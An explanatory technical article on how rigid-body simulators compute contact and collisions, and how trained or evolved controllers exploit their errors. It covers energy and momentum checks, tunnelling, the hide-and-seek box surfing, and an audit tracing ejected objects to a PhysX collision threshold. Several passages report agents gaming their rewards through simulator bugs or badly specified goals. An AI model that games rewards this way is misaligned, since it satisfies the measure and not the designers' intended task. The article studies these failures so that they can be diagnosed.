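# Contact, constraint and integration errors in rigid-body simulators that learned controllers exploit

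## How a simulator computes one step, and what it means to exploit it

A rigid-body simulator is a program that computes how solid bodies move under gravity, motor forces and contact, assuming the bodies never bend. Roboticists use these simulators to plan motions, to test the safety of new controllers before running them on a robot, and often to train the controllers.

The controller, also called a *policy*, is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations such as joint angles into motor commands. A learning algorithm trains it by trial and error. It runs the controller in the simulator, adds up a reward such as metres walked, and adjusts the network to increase the reward on later attempts. Evolutionary algorithms similarly test a population of controllers, keep the best scorers and mutate them.

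The physics engines behind this work, including MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE and PhysX, all approximate the passage of time, contact and friction, and often the joints. The errors are usually too small to matter, but a controller trained for reward can come to depend on them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated soft robots that sank into the floor and drifted across it, using energy that the engine added when it corrected the overlap and that a real floor would not supply.

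### One step, in order

Simulated time moves in jumps whose length, the timestep *h*, is typically a few milliseconds. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), which compares the contact methods in the main engines, distinguishes event-driven simulators from time-stepping ones. Event-driven simulators locate the instant of each collision, while time-stepping simulators advance by *h* regardless of what happens in between. Most robotics simulators use time-stepping because predicting every collision in a complicated scene is intractable.

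MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of its manual that sets out the method, lists 26 stages in a step. They boil down to four jobs.

The engine first detects collisions. It calculates where every body is from the joint positions, discards the pairs that are far apart and runs a geometric test on the rest. For each pair in contact, the test returns a point, a normal direction (perpendicular to the touching surfaces) and a signed distance, which is negative when the bodies penetrate each other.

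Next, the engine assembles the constraints into a matrix *J*. Each contact, each joint at its limit and each closed loop of links adds one or more rows. Multiplying *J* by the joint velocities gives the velocities at the constraints, such as how fast a foot is approaching the floor.

Then it solves for the forces. The equation of motion is

M dv/dt + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here *v* lists the velocities of the system and *dv/dt* its accelerations. *M* is the inertia matrix, which describes how strongly each joint resists acceleration and how accelerating one joint affects the others. *c* combines gravity with the Coriolis and centrifugal effects of rotating parts. The applied forces *τ* come from motors, joint springs and dampers, and any outside push. *f* holds the constraint forces, and the transpose *Jᵀ* converts them from forces at a contact into forces at the joints. For a 1 kg block resting on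 a floor, with upward motion as the only coordinate, *M* is 1 kg, *c* is 9.81 N, *τ* is zero and *J* is 1, so *f* must be 9.81 N for the block to stay still.

Everything in that equation except *f* and the acceleration follows directly from the current state and the motor commands. The force *f* is hard to find because a floor pushes back exactly as hard as needed, which depends on whatever else is pressing on the block, including forces at other contacts that are also unknown.

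Finally the engine integrates, which means that it turns accelerations into new velocities and positions. In the simplest common scheme, semi-implicit Euler, one whole step reads

M(v⁺ − v) = h(τ − c) + Jᵀλ, and then q⁺ = q + h v⁺

where *q* is position, the plus sign marks values at the end of the step, and *λ* = *hf* is the impulse, force times duration.

The engine measures the geometry once, at the start of each step, and holds it fixed for the whole step. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that this saves a great deal of computation, but that a time-stepping method then cannot avoid some penetration unless it adds a computationally demanding correction of positions. A body can travel, turn and overlap with another between measurements, and the engine does not detect this until the next one.

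### What an ideal contact would do

The solver has laws to aim at. For bodies that do not deform there are three.

Bodies do not overlap, and a contact can push but not pull. So the gap is never negative, the normal force is never negative, and at least one of the two is zero: a foot in the air feels no force from the floor. This either-or rule is complementarity, also known as the Signorini condition. For bodies already touching, engines usually impose it on velocities:

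f_N ≥ 0, u_N ≥ 0, f_N u_N = 0

with *f_N* the normal force and *u_N* the speed at which the bodies separate. (An impact with bounce needs an extra term, governed by restitution, the ratio of separation speed to approach speed.)

Coulomb's law limits the tangential friction force *f_T* to a magnitude of at most *μf_N*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *f_N* is the normal force. The contact forces that satisfy this limit, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a cone called the friction cone. Under the maximum dissipation principle, friction at a sliding contact removes as much energy as the limit allows, so it has magnitude *μf_N* and points opposite to the sliding velocity *u_T*.

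Together, the laws allow each contact to stick, slide or lift off. The outcome depends on the velocity at the end of the step, which in turn depends on the forces. The resulting problem is not convex, so the standard optimization methods, which rely on every local minimum being a global minimum, do not apply directly. Le Lidec and colleagues review the usual simplifications and find that each one violates at least one of the laws.

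Simulators simplify contact by modeling it as either hard or soft. In a hard model, the contact force jumps from zero to whatever is needed to prevent penetration, rather than varying with penetration depth. A soft, or compliant, model allows some penetration and applies a force that depends on it. MuJoCo is soft by design. According to its manual, real materials deform, and when a deformed surface pushes a body away, the normal force and separation speed are both positive, so strict complementarity should not hold.

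Le Lidec and colleagues question the amount of softness. They point out that MuJoCo sets its compliance as a small fraction of a quantity computed from the masses and contact geometry, not from any material property, and they call this a numerical trick. Both sides seem partly right. Real soles and fingertips are soft, but MuJoCo's stiffness is chosen to suit the solver rather than measured from them, and a controller trained in the simulator learns to walk with that stiffness.

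### Coordinates, and forces by successive guesses

Engines also differ in how they describe a jointed body. For example, an arm on a fixed base might have six links joined by six hinges. In maximal coordinates, each link has six degrees of freedom, 36 in all, and each hinge is a constraint that removes five, leaving six for the whole arm. In generalized coordinates, the engine stores only the six joint angles.

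With maximal coordinates, the solver has to find 30 joint-holding forces at every step, and small errors in them make the links separate at the hinges. The buildup of these errors over many steps is called constraint drift. Joint angles prevent it because every set of six angles describes a connected arm, though a closed loop, such as two hands gripping one bar, needs constraints in either system. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, ODE and Bullet began with maximal coordinates, while DART and MuJoCo used generalized coordinates, which Bullet later made its default. MuJoCo also lets users model joints as constraints, but its manual advises against this because it is slower and less accurate.

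Drift also occurs because a velocity constraint stops a violation from growing but doesn't correct one that already exists. Engines therefore often use Baumgarte stabilization, which feeds back a fraction of the existing violation as a corrective velocity or force. This limits the drift, but no real hinge or floor supplies such a correction.

Now the solver itself. The classic iterative method is projected Gauss-Seidel, the default in many engines because it is simple and can stop at any time. It begins with a guess for all the contact impulses and visits the contacts one by one. At each it computes the velocity that the current guess would produce there, changes that contact's impulse by just enough to cancel any approach, and resets the result to zero if it has come out negative:

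λ_i ← max(0, λ_i − u_i / G_ii)

where *u_i* is the separation speed at contact *i* under the current guess and *G_ii* is how much a unit impulse at that contact changes the speed. Friction gets a similar update with its own cap. Fixing one contact disturbs its neighbours, so the solver goes round again. Each round is a sweep, or iteration.

This can work well or badly, depending on the masses. Suppose one 1 kg block rests on another, and one unit of impulse holds up 1 kg for one step. The floor must supply 2 units, and the lower block must pass 1 unit to the upper. If the solver starts from zero and visits the floor contact first, the first sweep gives 1 unit at the floor and 0.5 between the blocks, the second gives 1.5 and 0.75, and the third gives 1.75 and 0.875. The error halves with every sweep, so about a tenth of a percent remains after ten. If the upper block is 1,000 kg instead, the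 error shrinks by only a thousandth per sweep. An engine that stops after ten sweeps then has the floor supplying about one percent of the impulse the stack needs, and the blocks sink.

Engines reduce this problem by starting from the previous step's forces, which helps while a contact persists but not when a new one begins. Even so, when Le Lidec and colleagues placed a 1,000 kg cube on a one-gram cube, the contact-by-contact solvers ran out of iterations and produced unrealistic motion, while methods that treat all contacts together handled the case. MuJoCo's developers report that for typical robot models, ten sweeps give a result practically indistinguishable from the exact optimum. Typical robots don't have such extreme mass ratios, but a controller in training, or an evolutionary algorithm that also designs the body, may produce situations that are far from typical.

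### The energy and momentum accounts

Mechanics provides two balance checks that can show a simulated motion is impossible, and neither requires looking inside the solver.

Multiply the equation of motion by the velocities and it becomes a statement about power. Coriolis and centrifugal terms do no work, and gravity only trades height for speed, so if *E* is kinetic plus gravitational energy,

dE/dt = vᵀτ + (Jv)ᵀf

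The term *vᵀτ* is the power of motors, springs, dampers and outside pushes. The other term is the power of the constraint forces, and for an ideal contact with a floor that does not move its sign is known. The normal part, *f_N u_N*, is zero by complementarity. The friction part is −*μf_N* times the sliding speed while the contact slides, and zero while it sticks. So an ideal floor can take energy out of a robot but never put any in. A soft floor can store some and return it, like a spring, though never more than it received. Over any stretch of time, then, with spring energy included in *E*,

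change in E = work by motors + other external work − dissipation

and dissipation cannot be negative. Suppose a 10 kg hopping robot stands still, with no energy stored in springs, and its motors do 50 J of work in one push. It can rise by at most 50 / (10 × 9.81), or about half a metre. If it rises 80 cm, some 28 J came from nowhere.

Momentum is an even stricter constraint. Motor torques and collisions between parts of the body act in equal and opposite pairs, so only outside forces can change the body's total momentum. In the air, the centre of mass follows the same parabola whatever the limbs do. On a flat floor, friction limits horizontal acceleration. Over a stretch that begins and ends with the same vertical velocity, the floor's upward impulse equals weight times duration, and the friction impulse is at most *μ* times that, so the average horizontal acceleration cannot exceed *μg*.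 With *μ* = 0.5, the limit is 4.9 m/s². A simulated runner that goes from rest to 10 m/s in one second on such a floor, with nothing else to push against, violates this limit even if its gait looks natural.

Such accounts identify real differences between contact models. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube sliding along a plane and compared the energy each method computed with the energy theory gives at every moment. A relaxation of complementarity like MuJoCo's differed significantly from theory. The contact model of another engine, RaiSim, had a smaller error but dissipated too little energy. Only a solver that kept all three contact laws came close to the theoretical values.

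Every integrator makes small energy errors, even on motions that exploit nothing, so a tiny imbalance in one step matters only if such imbalances build up into a surplus. Energy and momentum checks can also miss a foot passing through a thin wall, because a body that does so at constant velocity conserves both. The geometry therefore needs a separate check.

### Simulator errors, wrong parameters, wrong rewards

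A controller may score well in simulation and badly outside it for quite different reasons, but people tend to call every case cheating.

A simulator error breaks a law that the engine should enforce. Energy appears from nothing, momentum changes with no outside force, or a limb passes through solid geometry. An exploit is behaviour that loses its reward when such an error is fixed.

Now suppose that the engine is flawless but its friction coefficient is 1.0 where the laboratory floor has 0.5. The controller learns to lean into turns that the real robot cannot hold, so it fails in the laboratory. It has not exploited the simulator in this sense, because the simulated motion is physically consistent and a floor with that much grip could exist. Better measurement fixes this problem, and so can domain randomization, which means training across many values of the parameter.

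A wrong parameter can produce behavior that looks like a broken physical law. MuJoCo, for example, lets users describe joint damping by a polynomial in velocity, and some coefficients make the damper add energy to the system. The compiler does not check for this.

Exploiting a badly chosen reward is different from exploiting a simulator error, because the physics can be entirely correct. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside. It flipped the red block over. A real arm could collect the same reward by flipping a real block. Lehman and colleagues retell an older example, from the creatures that computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved in the early 1990s. Rewarded for average speed over the ground, the creatures grew tall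 and rigid and fell over. Falling is physically realistic, so Sims left the laws of motion unchanged and fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

Strange behavior is not a reliable sign of an error either. In the same collection, a six-legged robot had to walk without its feet ever touching the ground, which the researchers had thought impossible. It did so by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

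Krakovna and colleagues use a broader definition. They count the training environment as part of the task specification, so they treat exploiting a simulator bug as a kind of specification gaming. They see the underlying fault as "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer assumed something false about the world. That is a fair description of what the cases have in common, but the narrower definition is more useful for choosing a repair. A better reward does not fix a simulated floor that bodies can pass through, and a smaller timestep does not fix a flawed reward for stacking Lego.

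In principle, the definition also provides a test for exploitation, which is to remove the suspected error, rerun the same controller and check whether it still earns the reward. But according to MuJoCo's documentation, contact amplifies any numerical difference between two runs, in every rigid-body simulator and in real physics. A controller that is merely fragile may therefore lose reward after a harmless change. Lost reward is much stronger evidence of exploitation when the original run also shows an energy surplus.

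### Why training turns up the errors

A metre gained through a faulty collision raises the reward as much as a metre gained by a good stride, and the learning algorithm reinforces whichever commands came before. A controller can therefore learn to exploit an error under fairly mild conditions. It must be able to trigger the error with the motors and body it has, and to do so repeatedly. Determinism, usually a virtue in a simulator, makes repetition easier. In MuJoCo, for example, the same state and command produce the same mistake every time. The error must also raise the reward, so a walker rewarded for moving forward will not learn to use one that throws it backwards.

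Training finds rare simulator errors partly because it runs so many steps. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (2001), Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with a commercial engine, MathEngine. A typical run had 300 creatures and 50 to 100 generations, with 10 to 50 simulated seconds per evaluation at a timestep of 0.05 seconds. That makes roughly 3 to 30 million steps, or somewhat fewer because they stopped hopeless cases early. Le Lidec and colleagues say modern reinforcement learning calls the simulator billions of times. An error that occurs once in a million steps would then occur thousands of times, and training needs to encounter only a few that happen to help the controller before it begins favouring the behaviour that led to them.

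In his 1994 account of his evolved virtual creatures, Sims warned that anything evolving in the simulator was bound to find and exploit bugs that let energy leak in, and even round-off error. He added that this was an amusing way to debug physics code, but perhaps not the most practical. His web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, still offers a reel of outtakes showing unexpected ways of cheating.

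Taylor and Massey reached nearly the same view from experience. Some of their creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at its timestep, so the solver failed to converge and the bodies flew apart. They judged that an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably find such weaknesses in any engine. However, their runs also produced plenty of swimmers that didn't exploit simulator errors, many of them snake-like. Evolution also can't exploit an error that no available body or motor can trigger.

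It is much harder to say how often exploits happen, because much of the case evidence is anecdotal. Many of the best-known stories come from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, who sent a call to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32. Before that, researchers had mostly shared such stories by word of mouth. The accounts are first-hand and are described in the collection as fact-checked, which makes them considerably more credible. But Lehman and colleagues call the collection a "greatest hits", chosen for surprise, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Not all of the 32 accounts involve physics, and Lehman and colleagues suggest that a badly chosen measure of success is probably a more common source of surprise than a bug.

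The stories also vary in how clearly they show the cause. The most useful ones report what happened after a repair. After Sims patched his simulator, his later creatures found ways to move that broke no physical laws. To fix the drifting soft robots, the researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the timestep rule together, so the story doesn't show which change mattered most.

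## Missed and false collisions

The solver can act only on the contacts that collision detection gives it. If detection misses a real contact, a limb passes through something solid. If it reports a contact that doesn't exist, the solver pushes on a body that nothing is touching. A controller could exploit either error, by taking a shortcut through a wall or by being pushed without touching anything.

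### Finding the contacts

Testing every pair of bodies exactly would take too long. A scene with 100 bodies has 4,950 pairs, most of them far apart. Engines therefore start with a quick pass called the broad phase, which draws a box around each body and keeps only the pairs whose boxes overlap. The boxes are slightly too big, so this pass also keeps some pairs that aren't touching. Testing those extra pairs takes time but does no other harm.

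The remaining pairs go to the narrow phase, which works on the shapes themselves. For convex shapes, meaning shapes without dents or holes, a standard method is GJK, named after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi, who published it in 1988. It replaces shapes A and B with a single shape made up of all the differences *a* − *b*, where *a* is a point in A and *b* is a point in B. This new shape is also convex. If A and B share a point, one of the differences is zero, so the new shape contains the origin. Otherwise the gap between A and B equals the distance from the origin to the new shape. In one dimension, if A runs from 0 to 2 cm and B from 5 to 6 cm, the differences run from −6 to −3 cm, and the gap is 3 cm.

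GJK computes corners of the difference shape as it needs them, without building the whole shape. The shape's farthest corner in a given direction is A's farthest corner in that direction minus B's farthest corner in the opposite direction. The algorithm keeps up to four of these corners, which form a point, a segment, a triangle or a tetrahedron. In each round it finds the spot on this small figure nearest to the origin, drops the corners not needed to describe that spot, and adds the difference shape's farthest corner in the direction from that spot toward the origin. It stops when no new corner brings it closer. If the tetrahedron encloses the origin, the bodies overlap, and the engine runs another routine to find the depth of the overlap and the shortest way out.

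Because of rounding errors, a triangle whose corners lie almost on one line has no reliable perpendicular direction, so an implementation usually replaces it with one of its edges. The implementation needs a threshold for how close to a line the corners must be, and one version of PhysX used a bad threshold.

GJK also requires convex shapes, and a basket is not convex. Its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses it, would fill in the space inside. Software therefore cuts the mesh into convex pieces, a process called convex decomposition. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene in which a can has 22 pieces and a basket has 54, which makes 1,188 possible pairs of pieces. The pieces only approximate the original surface, and a thin wall becomes many small slabs.

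### Shapes, filters and contact limits

Collision shapes often differ from the visible ones even without a decomposition. A simulator may model a shin as a cylinder with rounded ends and a detailed foot as a plain box. A walker can then catch the edge of a step with an invisible corner of that box. Similarly, a gripper can lift a mug by a handle whose hole is filled in the collision shape. A controller that relies on these errors still fails on the real robot, but they are closer to a wrong parameter than to a broken physical law, because someone could build a robot with exactly those shapes.

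Neighbouring links of a robot usually overlap at the joint that connects them, so an engine has to ignore or modify contact between them. Sims let connected parts of his virtual creatures overlap, but he trimmed the collision shape of the smaller part so that it couldn't swing through the larger one. Many robot models disable contact among all of the robot's links. This saves computation and prevents crude collision shapes from jamming against each other, but it also lets a walker swing one leg through the other. Doing so doesn't violate conservation of energy or momentum, so detecting it requires measuring the distance between the legs or running the controller again with self-collision switched on.

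Krakovna and colleagues show a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to a simulator bug but don't identify the bug. Faulty contact between the legs could explain the sliding, but so could faulty friction at the floor.

Engines also limit the number of contact points. Two flat faces touch over an area, but a typical solver works with individual points, so the engine keeps a few for each pair, often four. Four points near the corners can hold a box level, but the box may rock slightly if the selection changes between steps. Some engines also limit the total for the whole scene and drop any contacts beyond that limit, which matters most on GPUs.

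### Tunnelling, and what it costs to prevent

Even a perfect geometric test can miss a collision that starts and ends between time steps, an error called tunnelling. A foot moving at 10 m/s covers 4 cm in a 4 ms step. If the toe is treated as a single point, it passes through a 2 cm wall in 2 ms, so the engine misses the wall about half the time, depending on when the steps fall.

More generally, a part of thickness *d* overlaps a wall of thickness *w* while it travels a distance *w* + *d*. At speed *v* it can skip the wall completely if

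v h > w + d

A toe 1 cm thick that moves 4 cm per time step overlaps a 2 cm wall for only 3 cm of that travel, so an engine that checks for overlap once per step misses the collision about a quarter of the time. At the same speed, the engine always detects a foot at least 2 cm thick, but the foot may still get through. The narrow phase returns the shortest way out of an overlap. Once the foot's centre has passed the middle of the wall, the shortest way out is forward, so the engine pushes the foot out the far side.

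The simplest remedy is a shorter step. With a 1 ms step, the foot moves 1 cm at a time and the engine detects the wall early, but running four times as many steps takes about four times as much computation. Sims's simulator shortened a step only when a new overlap exceeded a tolerance.

Another remedy is to start handling contacts before the bodies touch. In SAPIEN, a simulator built on PhysX, each shape has a 10 mm margin, called the contact offset, so the engine considers contact between two shapes once they come within 20 mm. For the point-like toe approaching the wall, this widens the detection zone from 2 to 4 cm, which is just enough for the example. But wide margins make the engine calculate contacts for many pairs that never touch.

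Continuous collision detection calculates when, within the step, two bodies first meet. One method is conservative advancement. Suppose GJK measures a gap of 3 cm and no point on either body is moving faster than 10 m/s relative to the other. The bodies can't touch for at least 3 ms, so the engine moves them forward by 3 ms and measures again. It repeats this until the gap is negligible or the step ends. Rotation slows the method down. The engine has to allow for the full speed of a spinning limb's tip, even when the tip isn't getting much closer to the other body, so each advance is shorter.

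Every advance requires another distance calculation, and the broad phase has to use boxes that cover each body's whole path, which lets more pairs through. At the moment of impact, the engine can stop the body and discard the rest of its motion, or solve the impact and continue. Stopping takes little computation but gives the wrong motion, because a foot that arrives 1 ms into a 4 ms step loses 3 ms of movement. Continuing may take many smaller steps when a robot touches several things at once, and time-stepping exists to avoid this extra computation. Engines that offer continuous detection therefore commonly make it optional, for use on a few fast bodies.

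Rigid IPC, a research simulator, does the extra computation needed to guarantee that no step ends with two bodies intersecting. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 of its difficult test scenes in Rigid IPC, MuJoCo and PhysX, and counted an error whenever a body exceeded 1.5 times the speed of a free fall from the scene's highest starting point. Rigid IPC and MuJoCo had no errors. PhysX had one, when a heavy cube landed on a light one. The cubes overlapped by up to 32 mm, and the light cube left at 63 m/s, 4.7 times the free-fall speed. Better detection of false contacts wouldn't have prevented this error, because the cubes really did overlap.

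### Creatures that clapped themselves into the air

Lehman and colleagues report that some of the creatures in Sims's simulator evolved to jump by exploiting a bug in the collision code. When they struck the corners of two body parts together, the bug threw them into the air.

A real creature can jump higher by swinging its limbs, because the floor pushes back harder while the limbs accelerate upward. But a collision between two limbs can't change the body's total momentum, and without explosives or springs it can't add mechanical energy either. The creatures' reward depended on an error in the simulated physics, so this is a clear exploit in the sense used here.

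Corners are difficult for collision code to handle. The direction of the push is clear when two faces meet, but when two corners meet, a tiny change in position can turn the shortest path out of the overlap by a large angle. The bug may have worked this way, though a fault in the response to the collision would produce the same behaviour. Some of Sims's creatures also grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with the paddles, exploiting an error in how the simulator conserved momentum. Disabling self-collision would have stopped both tricks, but it would also have let limbs pass through one another.

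### What the hide-and-seek agents exploited

A much better-known case mostly involves something other than missed or false collisions. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Hiders got a reward of 1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers got the opposite. The agents were spheres that could push themselves along the floor, turn, grab a nearby object and lock objects in place. The arena had movable boxes, two ramps and fixed walls.

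The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. The researchers expected no further strategies. After 380 million episodes, the seekers began box surfing, the researchers' name for bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. In response, the hiders learned to lock the boxes before building.

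A person standing on a box on a real floor can't move it along by pulling steadily on it, because the pull and the reaction at their feet cancel. In the game, an agent's movement command applied a force directly to its body, whether or not it was touching the ground. The grab command attached the agent to the box beneath it, so the force moved them both. In the equation of motion from the previous section, this force is part of *τ*, as an external force that the designers added, and momentum balances once it is included.

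So box surfing doesn't depend on a collision error. It would still work with a perfect contact solver, but not if agents could push themselves only when standing on the floor. By the definition used here, it exploits the design of the environment, not the simulator.

Baker and colleagues list two other kinds of unwanted behaviour. Hiders sometimes ran away from the environment while shielding themselves with boxes, which is a problem with the boundary rules. The version they describe penalizes agents for going too far outside an 18-metre square. They also report that agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation, and OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says in its post about the project that this happens quite often when people build environments. These remarks are credible first-hand evidence that physics exploits occurred, but they don't include the contact errors involved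 or how much reward the agents gained, and the famous box surfing shouldn't be used to fill in those details.

### The can that left the basket at 22 m/s

In an October 2026 audit, Zhou and colleagues traced a false collision to a line of engine code. They built a monitoring program, SimuGuard, for benchmarks that score robot controllers by how often they complete a task. They mainly studied RoboTwin 2.0, which runs on SAPIEN with PhysX 5.3.1 and a 4 ms step. They tested two controllers on it, LingBot-VA, which predicts future video along with its actions, and HyVLA, which turns images and a written instruction into actions.

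In one episode, LingBot-VA places a 10-gram can in a basket and lets go. The can is drifting at 0.2 m/s, with no part of the robot touching it. One physics step later it is moving at 22 m/s, having gained 2.4 J, enough to throw it about 25 metres straight up. It flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure. A single physics step is too short for the benchmark's cameras to catch, so the video shows the can in flight but not what launched it.

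SimuGuard records the motor commands before every physics step and the position, speed and contacts of every body after it. It flags an object that has recently touched something and then changes speed by at least 0.35 m/s within one 4 ms step, about nine times the acceleration of gravity. The object must also travel at least 4 cm soon afterwards. SimuGuard then discards events that a fall could explain and events in which the robot pushed the object through another body, for example by shoving a basket with bread inside. It labels the remaining events contact artifacts.

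Finding the cause of an artifact requires repeating the episode exactly. In PhysX, restarting from a state saved just before the artifact doesn't work, because bodies in contact drift millimetres to centimetres from their positions in the original run. SimuGuard instead rebuilds the scene from its random seed and replays the recorded commands from the first step. It also restores anything the benchmark's own code changed between steps. In a check on 96 failed RoboTwin episodes, 2.42 million steps in total, every replay matched the recording bit for bit. A rerun is the same replay with one setting changed, usually from 0.1 s before the artifact, so any difference in the outcome comes from that setting.

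In the can-and-basket task, PhysX reported overlaps that did not exist. Across 99 artifacts, the median reported overlap at the moment of ejection was 21.5 mm. But in the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces reported as overlapping were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 mm during the step.

The error came from the test for degenerate triangles in GJK. PhysX 5.3.1 discards a triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c* if

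|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. The cross product is twice the triangle's area, so the rule rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², however well shaped it is. A right triangle with two 1.8 cm sides already fails. The limit 2⁻²³ is a standard measure of rounding error for single-precision numbers near 1, but here the engine compared it with an area squared, which depends on the size of the objects. Small pieces of a thin basket wall produce triangles below the limit.

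When PhysX discards a good triangle, GJK stops making progress and returns points that aren't the closest ones. In the episode with the 22 m/s can, it returned a distance of 26.95 mm for pieces 21.1 mm apart. The contact code then used those points to choose a face and picked one on the far side of a piece, so it counted the gap plus the thickness of the piece as penetration. The solver removed this false overlap within one step. Covering 21.5 mm in 4 ms takes 5.4 m/s, close to the 4.36 m/s change in speed that the researchers measured.

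PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the limit to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 mm². Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions. With the old limit, the code reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, and with the new one it produced none of them, while four real contacts kept their depth. This is strong evidence that the old limit caused the false contacts, since the test changed only that constant.

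### Changing one setting at a time

A false contact does little harm if the engine responds to it gently. To compare responses, the researchers placed the can, with no robot present, at 300 positions around where it was in the recorded accident. In nearly all of them, the can truly overlapped the basket. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved 4 cm away.

| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed | Distance | Time to remove the overlap |
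|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, depenetration at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, depenetration at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default (20 ms time constant) | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm | 38.6 ms |
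| MuJoCo, 8 ms time constant | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm | 10.6 ms |

More solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed. Iterations help the solver satisfy the contacts it is given, and satisfying this one meant pushing the bodies apart at high speed. With RoboTwin's settings, the median exit speed was 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm and 9.4 m/s for deeper ones.

The researchers tested Bullet only in a simpler setup, where they pushed the can straight down into the basket's floor. From a 20 mm overlap, the can came out at 4.20 m/s in PhysX, 1.05 m/s in MuJoCo and 1.02 m/s in Bullet. A stronger error-correction setting raised the speed in Bullet to 10.22 m/s, so the settings matter at least as much as the choice of engine.

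Reruns of the recorded episodes showed the same pattern. LingBot-VA had 21 failures with an artifact in the can-and-basket task. Limiting the depenetration speed to 1 m/s turned 18 of them into successes. Making the can heavier did the same for 14, and adding solver iterations for 12, although with the added iterations the can still reached a median peak speed of 11.2 m/s. Shrinking the contact offset from 10 mm to 1 mm turned 19 into successes. With a smaller offset, the engine calculates fewer contacts between separate pieces, so fewer can be wrong.

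### What the false contacts did to the scores

Artifacts clustered in five tasks that involve thin-walled containers. They appeared in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on those tasks, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. The researchers then replayed the affected episodes, limiting depenetration only for the ejected object and only for 0.3 s around the artifact. LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%, and HyVLA's rose from 90.0% to 91.0%.

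They then replaced the constant in PhysX and ran the controllers again. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the released engine, and episodes with artifacts fell from 12 to none. Of the 83 scenes in both sets, LingBot-VA succeeded on eight only in the repaired engine and on two only in the released one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. HyVLA had more trials and gives firmer evidence. Its successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300, and its episodes with artifacts fell from 40 to one. The repair made no real difference on 39 other tasks, where LingBot-VA succeeded 719 times out of 780, compared with 721 before.

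The researchers also compared five controllers on a real robot. After the repair, the rank correlation between simulated and real results rose from 0.40 to 0.97, but this increase depends on small differences in score. The top four controllers scored between 20 and 24 out of 30 on the robot and between 94 and 98 out of 100 in the repaired simulator. HyVLA succeeded in 196 of a further 200 episodes in the repaired simulator, which would move it up the simulated ranking and away from its fourth place on the robot.

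None of these controllers learned to use the error. The audit tested controllers that were already trained, and the ejections mostly made them fail. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstration, a fixed program given the exact location of every object, also failed in 22 can-and-basket scenes, and 16 of those failures contained an ejection. RoboTwin skips any scene where its demonstration fails, so the error also affected which scenes the controllers faced.

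Some successes depended on the error, though. Of LingBot-VA's 19 successes that contained an artifact, 10 became failures when the researchers replayed them with the limited depenetration. Most of the 19 came from the can-and-basket task, where a can that flies up may land back inside. In the same replays, 21 of the 40 failures became successes. As a control, the researchers applied the limit to 133 episodes without artifacts, and no outcome changed. The count of 10 may still be a little high, because a replay repeats the original commands even after the can starts to move differently, and a live controller could have adjusted. A learning algorithm trained on this reward would probably learn to keep cans away from thin walls, since the ejections caused more failures than successes. It would learn to trigger ejections only if it found a placement from which the can reliably fell back in.

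### How far to trust the flags

SimuGuard's detector was accurate on the can-and-basket task, which its designers studied most closely. Five robotics engineers watched 60 clips from the task without knowing which ones the detector had flagged. They judged 37 of the 40 flagged clips physically implausible, a precision of 92.5%, and none of the 20 unflagged clips, which the researchers had picked as hard cases.

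On RoboLab and RoboDojo, two benchmarks that run PhysX on a GPU, most flags were false alarms. One reviewer watched 200 flagged episodes and judged only 26% of flags on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo to be real artifacts. Many false alarms on RoboLab came from a shelf rack sliding on a table and from objects dropping at the start. The same reviewer found only one missed error in 200 unflagged episodes, a remote control stuck to an open gripper. The detector is therefore useful for choosing which episodes a person should watch, but a raw count of its flags would greatly exaggerate the problem. A separate rule for objects stuck to the gripper flagged 179 of 4,800 RoboLab episodes. The researchers checked 20 of these and found that the object really was sticking to the gripper or passing through it in 10.

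The repaired constant doesn't explain every false contact either. On RoboDojo, a tube tipping over the edge of a rack received a false contact about 10 mm deep, again through the far side of a thin wall, but the GPU's contact code doesn't use the faulty threshold. The researchers restarted a similar tube ejection from a state saved one step earlier. PhysX on the GPU reported a contact 13 mm deep and threw the tube at 2.6 m/s, while PhysX on the CPU found no overlap. The researchers haven't traced that error to its source.

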